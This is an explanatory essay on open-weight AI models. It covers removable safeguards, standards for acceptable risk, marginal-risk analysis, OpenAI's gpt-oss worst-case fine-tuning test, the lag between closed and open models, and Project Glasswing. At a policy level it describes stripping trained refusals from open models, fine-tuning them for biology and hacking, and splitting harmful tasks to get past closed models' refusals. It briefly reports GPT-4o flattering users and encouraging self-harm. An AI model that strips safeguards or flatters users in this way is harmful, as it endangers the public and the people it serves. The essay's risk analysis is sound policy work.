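# When open AI models with removable safeguards could still lead to acceptable outcomes

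## Open weights, removable safeguards and what counts as an acceptable outcome

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights. The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run, study and change the model. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude models, stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and people use it through a controlled service, such as a chatbot or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests).

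On July 24, 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign, according to *The Great AI Rift*, an NDTV opinion piece. *The Great AI Rift* also notes that both sides have a financial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that downloaded models run on, and the closed labs sell access that they would give away by publishing their models. A harder question than the commercial one is whether things could still go acceptably well in a world where anyone can have a capable model with its safeguards removed.

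### Open-weight and open-source

People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its code and a licence that puts few conditions on users. Most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data and code, and some, like Meta with Llama, attach restrictive licences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis of research written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, arranges the release options on a seven-step scale. The scale runs from models that no outsider can use, through apps and APIs, to the free publication of weights, data and code together. The weights become downloadable at the fifth step.

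For misuse, the fifth step is the one that matters, because people can use a model for harm without its training data. Some benefits of openness do require the data. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that outside scientists cannot fully reproduce a model's training from the weights alone. (Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.) A developer who publishes only the weights therefore takes on most of the misuse risk of openness and delivers part of its scientific benefit.

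### The controls that end with release

A company that runs a closed model keeps control of it after launch. It can monitor requests for signs of abuse and block the accounts behind them. It can add filters, which are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. When it finds a fault, it can correct the version everybody uses or withdraw it. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses these controls. It no longer sees who runs the model or for what purpose, users can switch off any filter that came with the download, and a corrected version protects only the people who install it. Users can also turn off the hidden marks that some providers add to text and images to identify them as AI-generated.

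*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to illustrate that developers can't recall an open-weight model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can delete a dangerous model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can share it again.

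Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, whereas a developer that waits can still release them later. Waiting therefore has its own value whenever the delay is likely to bring new information about what the model can do.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this safeguard stays in place after release because it is part of the weights. However, anyone who holds the weights can remove it cheaply, and stripped models (copies without the trained refusals) tend to appear within days of a popular release. Researchers at Waterloo and at FAR.AI, a non-profit security group, tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, MIT researcher Casper (2025) put the number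 of stripped models on Hugging Face at about 7,000.

The largest models demand hardware and expertise that few people have. Tse and colleagues explain that a single well-equipped team weakens this barrier for everyone else by publishing a copy without the safeguards. People who could never have made that copy can then download it, though they still need to own or rent a machine that can run it.

Control over closed models is imperfect too. Users talk them out of their refusals, and thieves could steal their weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. But the provider of a closed model can still respond after the first misuse. Companies that run open models can add their own protections. In guidance summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA argue that openness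 alone does not determine how risky a system is, and they advise companies to add filters, access limits and human oversight to the models they run. At a bank, for example, these measures will catch accidents and careless staff, but they have no effect on somebody who downloaded the model to do harm.

### Three standards for "acceptable"

Much of the dispute over open weights turns on the word "acceptable", and the parties often apply different standards without announcing it.

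Under a *net-benefit* standard, a release is acceptable if its benefits exceed its harms. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* comes close to this standard when it ranks the damage that restrictions would do to innovation and liberty above the security risk of the models. Under a *tolerable-harm* standard, the harm that a release adds must stay below what society can absorb, however large the benefits. This added harm, which researchers call marginal risk, is the harm beyond what the same people could already do by other means. Under a *no-catastrophe* standard, a release must not lead to an event from which a society would recover only with enormous difficulty, or never. Nobody can show that the chance of such an event is zero, so in practice this standard needs a ceiling on the probability.

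Tse and colleagues combine tolerable harm with absolute limits by sorting models into three zones. A model is "broadly acceptable" only if the risk stays low even for versions that others make by removing its safeguards. It is "tolerable" if keeping the risk down requires further measures, and "unacceptable" if it crosses a fixed red line, such as one for biological threats. The tolerable zone rarely allows publishing full weights, because publication ends many of the controls that would make the risk tolerable. For these models, they recommend staged release or access for vetted users.

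They also tie the limit to societal resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The same model could then be acceptable in a country whose hospitals keep tested backups but not in one whose hospitals don't. This seems right but incomplete, because open weights become available to the least prepared country on the same day as the best prepared one.

A forecast quoted by Defense One (2026) shows how much the standards can differ. Julie Merz, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that within a year attackers would hit every rural hospital and city council at once with ransomware, software that locks up files until the victim pays. If she is right, most people who think in terms of tolerable harm would immediately condemn the releases that made the attack possible, while a strict defender of net benefit would first want to see the gains elsewhere. Whether the attack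 counts as a catastrophe depends on where one draws the line, and few writers draw one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not want to ban open-weight models outright and supports mandatory safety testing for all models. His position presupposes that some test result would be bad enough to stop a release, and the argument is about which result that would be.

A hypothetical case shows how the standards differ. A developer publishes a capable model that stays in use for five years. Each year, businesses and schools gain 1.4 billion dollars of value from it, and security teams use it to prevent 600 million dollars of damage. Fraudsters using copies with the safeguards removed cause 300 million dollars of damage a year. There is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody uses such a copy in an attack that costs 500 billion dollars, which adds 500 million dollars of expected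 harm a year.

Over five years, the release has benefits of 10 billion dollars and expected harm of 4 billion, so it passes the net-benefit standard. But the chance of at least one catastrophic attack in that time is about 1 in 200. A government that accepts no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance must reject the release, even if the benefits were twice as large.

A defender of net benefit can argue that the refusal costs 6 billion dollars in expectation, that real people would have had that money or the health it buys, and that societies routinely accept small chances of disaster from dams and chemical plants. The reply is that averaging treats one ruinous event as equal to many small losses with the same total, even though a society can repair small losses as they come and may not be able to repair the ruinous one. Irreversibility strengthens this reply, because a dam's operator can lower the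 water after a warning, while the developer in the example has no comparable step to take after a near miss in the first year.

### Acceptable compared with what?

The figures above rest on a hidden assumption, namely that without this release nobody would have had such a model. To bring the assumption into view, one can write the net effect as

net effect = harm enabled − harm prevented − other benefits

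where a negative result means that the release does more good than harm. Each term is a difference between the world with the release and a comparison world without it. At least three comparison worlds appear in the debate.

In the *no-release* world, nobody publishes open models with removable safeguards. This is the natural comparison for a general ban, if a ban could work. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether anyone could implement such a ban and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

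In the *release-anyway* world, other developers publish similar models whatever this one decides. Good evidence supports this scenario at present. Casper spoke of capable open models arriving "every few weeks". Chinese companies publish many of them, and in July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into that line, since Xi also demanded security and controllability in the same speech and Beijing has not decided how to balance these goals. The supply of open models from China therefore depends on a policy that could change.

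In the *later-release* world, the model or one like it becomes public after a period when only selected users have it. Something like this happened in 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that Anthropic, their employer, first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after that model was announced, they were writing about GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai that also had strong cyber capabilities. Tse and colleagues describe GLM-5.3 itself as a staged release, in which vetted security partners evaluated the model before its weights were published. Fasano and colleagues say that Z.ai released it without meaningful safeguards. Both descriptions come from competitors with products to sell, and they are compatible,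 because staging allows time before publication but does not affect the copies that circulate afterwards.

The table compares the same hypothetical release with each alternative world. In the release-anyway row, a rival publishes an equivalent model one month later. In the later-release row, the developer waits six months while defenders repair what they can, which halves the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from then on. For simplicity, the model neither benefits nor harms the public during the wait.

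| Comparison world | Net effect of releasing now, over five years | Added chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No release | −6 billion dollars (a gain) | about 1 in 200 |
| Release anyway | −0.1 billion dollars (a very small gain) | about 1 in 12,000 |
| Later release | +0.5 billion dollars (a loss) | about 1 in 360 |

The model is the same in all three rows, but it passes the government's 1-in-1,000 test only when compared with the release-anyway world.

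The right comparison depends on who is deciding and what they can change. One developer among many cannot stop the others from releasing models, so it is often fair for that developer to compare its own release with a world where others release anyway. But every developer who reasons this way is one of the "others" in everyone else's reasoning, and together they produce the releases that each of them takes as given. Bengio and colleagues make the related point that each release in a series can look acceptable on its marginal risk while the series adds up to a large increase in total risk. Governments that can act on many developers at once should therefore be slower to accept the excuse that others would release anyway, at least for the developers they can regulate.

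All three terms also have to use the same comparison world. In practice they often do not, which lets people reach the answer they wanted. An advocate of openness may credit a release with everything defenders do with it, as if they would otherwise have had nothing, but dismiss the harm because attackers could have used another model. An opponent can make the opposite mistake, blaming the release for every attack while assuming that defenders would have managed with closed models.

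Even with a consistent comparison, the harms and benefits are hard to measure. A developer who cannot monitor a model cannot count the attacks it assisted or those it helped to prevent. Casper and colleagues list the difficulty of tracking spread, use and impact among the reasons open-weight models are hard to manage. Most estimates of the net effect will therefore rest on indirect evidence, such as experiments, incident reports and the history of earlier technologies.

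The outcome could still be acceptable in five main ways. A release may enable little harm, because attackers already have other means or lack something they need that no model supplies. Defenders may have time to prepare during the adaptation buffer, the interval between when a capability first appears in a few closed models and when it becomes widely available. Defenders may also gain more than attackers do from models they can run themselves, which would shift the offence-defence balance (whether an advance helps attackers or defenders more) in their favour. Chokepoints, which are steps outside the model such as ordering DNA, may stop a person whom a model's refusals would not have stopped. Finally, wide access may disperse power that a few companies or governments would otherwise hold. This benefit belongs in the last term of the formula and is the hardest of all to quantify.

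## How much harm an open release adds to what attackers can already do

An open release adds little harm if the people who want to misuse the model could do about as well without it. Researchers therefore estimate a release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that this is the way to judge the risks of openness. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to estimate marginal risk. Its 25 authors included academics and employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which publish or host open models. They checked seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, against their method and judged six incomplete.

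### Six steps, applied to phishing

The method has six steps. The following example shows what each step requires for phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message that tricks the recipient into giving away a password or money. All its figures are hypothetical.

An analyst starts by specifying who the attackers are, what resources they have and what method they use. "Criminals will use AI for fraud" is too vague to test, whereas "a small gang without technical skill will use a model to write personalised scam emails to company employees" is specific enough.

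The second step is to describe the risk that exists without open models. The gang already sends 100,000 emails a month, which its members write from templates. The third step is to describe the defences in place. Email filters and operating-system warnings catch suspicious messages whether a person or a model wrote them. They stop 98% of the gang's emails. Of the 2,000 that reach a reader, 1% succeed, so the gang has 20 victims a month.

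The analyst considers the model only at the fourth step, when looking for evidence of marginal risk. Emails from an open model with its safeguards removed are more convincing and fool 1.5% of readers, which makes 30 victims, ten more than before. A closed chatbot will also write a polite email about an unpaid invoice, and with its help the gang would have fooled 1.4% of readers and had 28 victims. The release therefore accounts for two of the ten extra victims.

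In the fifth step, the analyst estimates how easily defenders can adapt. If email providers react to the release with stricter filters that let through 1.8% of the gang's emails instead of 2%, the number of victims falls to 27, one fewer than without the release.

The last step, stating the uncertainties and assumptions, can overturn this result. The calculation assumes that the gang could already send as many emails as it liked. Suppose instead that personalising them had limited it to 5,000, and that the provider of a closed chatbot would notice the pattern and block the gang after 20,000. With the closed chatbot, the gang would have about 6 victims a month. With the open model, which nobody monitors, it sends 100,000 emails and has 30 victims before the filters change. The release now adds 24 victims rather than two, although the model writes the same emails. The added harm therefore depends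 on whether the gang was short of persuasive text or labour.

When Kapoor and colleagues reviewed published work on phishing, it had not settled how much harm open models add. They scored a 2023 paper by Hazell, who argued that language models let low-skilled fraudsters run personalised campaigns at scale. Hazell identified the threat clearly and discussed some defences, but did not analyse whether the emails would get past existing filters or examine the underlying assumptions. The paper shows that a model can write the emails, but not how many more people would lose money as a result.

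Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two harms and reached opposite results. They rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities as low, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users can adapt an open image model to one particular person, share the adapted version with people who have no technical skill, and run it on a laptop. The low rating dates from early 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search for vulnerabilities with open models. It also depends on their assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically.

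The fact that nobody has shown a marginal risk does not mean the risk is small. Kapoor and colleagues do not make that inference. They write that an incomplete study is insufficient evidence of added risk, and they call for better studies. They also state that their method is not a rule for deciding on releases, since it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is no evidence of safety. This slightly overstates the point, because years without such misuse are some evidence about the models available then, though very little about a model that can do things none of the earlier ones could.

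### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to measure beforehand how much risk the release would add. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the published version refuses dangerous requests, but that rate is weak evidence of how a version modified by an attacker would behave.

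The OpenAI team therefore modified gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, as an attacker might. They removed its refusals, and the resulting model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not have built such a model from scratch.

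They compared the specially trained gpt-oss with o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time, and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking from other developers. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its own safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The table shows how gpt-oss did.

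| Test | Against o3 | Against open rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | about 1 point better | level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | worse | no clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | worse | clearly better than all three |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | about level on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access |
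| Hacking contests and simulated networks | worse | not compared |

In hacking, the extra training made hardly any difference. No model got through any of the five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level contest problem to solve three quarters of them. An attacker who searches public code for flaws on a private machine may be able to fail that many times, but an attacker inside a live network would risk discovery.

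The team concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. OpenAI was judging its own product, but its researchers acknowledged the limits of the work. They did not give rival open models comparable training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. But they used a fairly small set of training material and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did.

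The difference between models can also be small when all of them are highly capable. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, is more concerned by the same results. Zhang reports that gpt-oss, presumably before its extra biology training, scored 1.2 points below o3 on laboratory know-how, and that the best models, open and closed, came within five points of the estimated score for human experts.

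A developer in 2026 may not be able to rely on this study to claim that open models add little, because its conclusion was about a difference, and both sides of that difference have since changed. Even before the study appeared, OpenAI had started treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so "weaker than o3" was unlikely to stay reassuring for long. By December 2025, according to Zhang, the open model DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests.

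The hacking result is dated because when gpt-oss failed, it was usually for reasons unrelated to hacking. It misjudged how long commands would take, handled its tools clumsily and gave up on promising approaches. Developers work on these faults anyway because they also affect paying customers, so a later model can become much better at hacking without anybody training it to hack. A year later, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 had strong cyber capabilities, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

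An old comparison can also overstate the harm a new release would add, which may be less than gpt-oss added if attackers already have several similar models. Only the procedure carries over to 2026. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating tests whenever the developer changes the model's training data, training methods, design, tools or release method. These triggers all concern the developer's own model. Marginal risk also changes when a rival publishes something better or defenders close a gap, so the list needs at least those two additions.

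### Do attackers really have a substitute?

Most defences of a particular release rest on the claim that attackers would manage without it, perhaps by using a closed model or another developer's open model. A related defence is that the model is so large that hardly anyone could afford to run it.

People do misuse closed models. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed safeguards through the services that let customers adapt a closed model. Some misuse is also hard to recognise. Security engineers routinely look for flaws in programs, so a provider can't easily tell whether a request to find them comes from an engineer or an attacker. In the OpenAI study, o3 refused only 0.7% of the hacking tasks and the original gpt-oss refused none. For tasks like these, removing a model's safeguards makes no difference, and the extra control a provider has over a closed model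 comes from monitoring and blocking its users.

But the comparison has to account for how hard it is to get harmful help from a substitute. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most an attacker could get from a closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. This is a reasonable upper limit, but it overestimates what a typical attacker gets because it leaves out failed attempts, blocked accounts and the chance that the provider notices. This makes the marginal risk of an open release look smaller than it is. The argument that an open release adds little to what attackers can get from closed models is strongest when providers cannot recognise misuse, and it weakens as requests become more plainly criminal.

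The claim that others will release similar models anyway can be tested only against models that are already available for download. When it refers to models that a rival may publish later, it is a forecast by someone with an interest in the answer. Even a correct forecast excuses only part of the harm, since a developer who publishes four months before a rival is still responsible for four months of misuse that would not otherwise have happened. The argument also fails for a model that leads the field, even if it leads only in one area. gpt-oss barely moved the frontier overall, but it was clearly ahead of every open model in the comparison at troubleshooting laboratory work. Tse and colleagues call for the most intensive testing and an outside audit when a release is above the level of the best closed models, and only light checks when it is far below that level.

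The cost of running the largest models is a real obstacle, and Tse and colleagues accept that it concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. To show how far the obstacle reaches, they divide potential users into four tiers:

- *Ordinary users* run models with ready-made software and depend on bypass tools that other people have published.
- *Skilled developers* can modify a model on a single machine.
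- *Professional teams* have the engineers to retrain a model fully and build automated systems around it.
- *Well-resourced actors* have expertise, data and computing power on the scale of a model developer.

A frontier model has to be stripped only once, so attackers below the top two tiers are a concern even though they couldn't do it alone. If a professional team spends 200,000 dollars removing the refusals from a very large model and shares the result, and 10,000 people download it, the work has cost 20 dollars per user. A criminal group could also run the model itself and charge for access, so that users wouldn't need a powerful machine.

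This weakens every safeguard that only makes tampering harder. Casper and colleagues think practical techniques can at best make harmful retraining sufficiently difficult. Even if a safeguard deters 99 teams out of 100, it protects nobody once the hundredth team removes it and publishes the modified model.

Some of the barrier remains, because running costs rise with use and so limit the size of an attack even when they no longer limit who can attempt one. A group that has spent millions on training a model for one attack also has less reason to share it than a hobbyist who removes refusals in order to impress other hobbyists. The tiers rank people mainly by what they can do to a model, which is only part of what makes an attacker dangerous. Zhang proposes six attributes, including prior knowledge of the field, money and the time an attacker is willing to give, and wants developers to specify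 them before running a test, as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer can dismiss a worrying result afterwards by deciding that the attacker was unrealistic.

### Many small additions

Suppose the comparison is sound and each new release really adds little. Ten releases follow one another, and each adds 5% to the yearly risk at the time. After one release, the risk is 1.05 times its original level. After two, it is 1.05 × 1.05, or about 1.10 times, and after ten

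1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times. The risk is now 63% above where it began, although no developer added more than 5%. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack started at 1 in 1,000, it is now about 1 in 610.

The rise goes unnoticed because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. OpenAI could compare gpt-oss with DeepSeek and Kimi, and the next developer could compare its model with gpt-oss. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and credits the concern to a 2025 paper by Alaga and Chen. Wallace and colleagues saw the same weakness in their own approach and advised developers to also consider absolute risk.

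One good reply from supporters of open release is that releases overlap. An attacker who already has a capable open model gains almost nothing from nine others of the same quality, so the harm each release adds should shrink towards zero instead of staying at 5%. This is right when the models are equally capable, but not when each is somewhat better than the last, which has been the usual pattern.

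The other reply is that defences improve too, partly because defenders use the same models. If each release raises the risk by 5% and defences then cut it by 5%, each round multiplies the risk by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, and after ten rounds it is about 2% lower than at the start. If defences cut it by only 3% each time, it ends up 20% higher. Modest progress in defence can therefore be enough to stop the risk from growing, though the margin is small.

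However, this reply depends on why the defences improved. If they would have improved by 5% a round even without any releases, the risk would have fallen by 40% over the same period. With the ten releases, society ends up slightly safer than at the start but faces 63% more risk than it would have without them. The better defences count in favour of openness only to the extent that openness produced them.

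One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. A regulator who measures every release against the original risk and tolerates a total increase of 25% would stop the fifth of the ten releases, though its developer could fairly complain that the model is no worse than the four before it. Another remedy is an absolute limit, like those in older industries. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Nobody can yet estimate an AI model's risk nearly that precisely, which helps explain why developers prefer to measure differences. Tse and colleagues take a looser approach, asking developers to review periodically whether the general rise in capability calls for a different threshold.

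### The same model in different societies

Tse and colleagues base their own threshold on four factors. The *deployment environment* is where people use a model and under what rules and oversight. The *threat source* is anyone or anything that could cause harm with the model, including careless users and faults in the model itself. The *enabling capability* is what the weights make possible once a well-resourced actor has modified them, so a developer must assess the most dangerous modified version rather than the published one. These three factors determine how much risk a release creates. *Societal resilience* is how much of that risk a society can absorb, and a model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds that amount.

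Tse and colleagues want a lower capability limit for open models than for closed ones, because publication widens the environment and the range of threat sources. They also allow the limit to rise if defenders use open models to protect themselves faster than attackers learn to exploit them, since society then becomes more resilient and can tolerate more capability.

The phishing gang steals 30 passwords a month in each of two countries. In the first, banks hold large transfers to new recipients for a day and call the customer, and three of the victims lose money. In the second, payments are instant and final, and 25 victims lose money. A government could reasonably accept the model in the first country and object to it in the second.

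But it could not act on that judgement, because the weights reach both countries at once. The gang can even work from the well-protected country and rob people in the other. If developers used the least prepared country as their standard, they could publish very few frontier models. If they used an average, they would knowingly leave some countries exposed. Tse and colleagues do not choose between these options.

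Resilience is also the hardest of the four to measure. A developer can test what its model can do, but Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that efforts to build resilience are uneven and largely untested, with little concrete evidence that most measures work against AI-related harm. A threshold that rises with resilience can therefore rise without good evidence that resilience has improved.

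So it matters who makes the judgement. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and gains if the line for acceptable release is high enough to allow its next open-weight model. Some of the terms it accepted run against that interest, notably the lower capability limits and the demand for worst-case testing. But Tse and colleagues ask for a holistic judgement on the four dimensions and give no formula for combining them. A developer that wants to publish a model can therefore be optimistic about resilience, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that the model had crossed the line.

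## Using the delay before open models catch up

A hospital may need a year to replace an old computer system, while a newly published model can be on thousands of machines within a day. To be ready for a dangerous capability, society has to start preparing during the adaptation buffer, the period when only a few closed models have that capability. The buffer is more useful the longer it lasts and the more preparation gets done in it.

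### The argument for a temporary delay

Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching a level somebody has already reached gets cheaper. A government can monitor the frontier by watching a few enormous computing clusters. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough for the attack, and more people can get such a model each year.

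Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping such models from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. She agrees that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people, but she objects that an indefinite ban would have to cover smaller and smaller machines, becoming more intrusive and less effective over time. She compares it to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because of the traces of uranium in its soil.

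Later figures support her point about cost. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two models on hacking tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released four months later, cost $6.12. Reaching frontier performance on a consumer graphics card takes longer, but still a year or less, according to *Open-weight models*, a page of results from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

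Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of a capability, as they already do when they keep their newest models closed. Researchers can also predict a capability earlier, so that preparation can begin from a clear forecast before any model has the capability. She thought the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to having this capability.

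Much of the work she would do in that time involves no AI. It includes training power grid operators, stockpiling protective equipment and planning for recovery after a large attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines such adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability at a given level of spread. The buffer temporarily restricts how many people have the capability, which gives society time to make lasting changes that limit the damage they can do with it. If nobody adapts, the delay still prevents misuse during those months, but the danger afterwards is as great as it would have been without the delay.

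### How long the delay lasts

Most recent estimates of the delay fall between four and seven months. They measure different things, so the method matters.

Epoch AI measured general ability with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This standard is lenient, because the open model only had to come out ahead in 5% of the statistical resamplings. When the researchers required the open model to have a strictly higher score, the gap grew to six months.

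AISI tested only hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also tested GLM-5.2. It found that the model's hacking ability matched that of a closed model from February 2026, four months older, and that its overall ability matched that of one from December 2025, six months older. Lyptus Research estimated the length of hacking tasks that models could complete, measured by the time a human would need, and found that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones, The Decoder reported.

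| Who measured | What they compared | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general ability, best open model each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, July 2026 | short hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| Lyptus Research | length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
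| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. CAISI found the open model closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, while Epoch's two results suggest the opposite, though for different models. Epoch gives two reasons why its May figure could be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Closed labs also sometimes hold back their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than outsiders can measure.

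All these figures give the age of the closed model that an open model has just matched, which is not the same as the time until open models match today's best. The difference was large in mid-2026. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat them. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which was about to become open-weight, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

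A common objection to relying on the buffer is that it is shrinking. AISI's measurements support this, with a gap of 6 to 10 months for the open models of early and mid-2025. Epoch's general measure rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. The evidence that the buffer is shrinking is therefore fairly good for hacking up to mid-2026, but weak for AI in general.

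Access to closed models could also shorten the buffer. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had built GLM-5.2 partly by distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and the claim is unproven. If it is true, selling access to a closed model helps competitors catch up, and restricting access to a small group of defenders would lengthen the buffer as well as determine who benefits from it.

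Planning for the lower figure is safer. A defender who prepares for a four-month delay will have finished some work early if it lasts seven, but if the defender counts on seven months and gets four, open models may catch up before the work is done.

### Project Glasswing

The largest attempt to use an adaptation buffer began on April 7, 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that day, withheld it from commercial release and launched Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software, according to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). The organisations named at the launch included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted in Privacy Guides Community's *Two More Major Linux Vulnerabilities Discovered* (2026). By late May the programme had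 about 50 partners. It later added roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

Finding flaws was the easy part. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month, and that several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

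Mozilla could repair its own product with its own staff. Repairs went far more slowly in the volunteer-maintained open-source software that much of the internet runs on. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 such projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. By May 22, human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be real and serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75.

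Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws they knew about, and about 2% of those the scan had probably uncovered. Anthropic gives three reasons for these low rates. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

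Anthropic's average of two weeks to fix a serious bug understates how long fixes take, because an average taken this early includes only bugs already fixed and leaves out the slow ones. A rough alternative is to assume that the 530 reports had been with maintainers for a month on average and that 14% get fixed each month. Half of the flaws would then still be open after about four and a half months, roughly as long as the shorter estimates of the buffer. The true pace may be better, since people tend to work faster as a deadline approaches.

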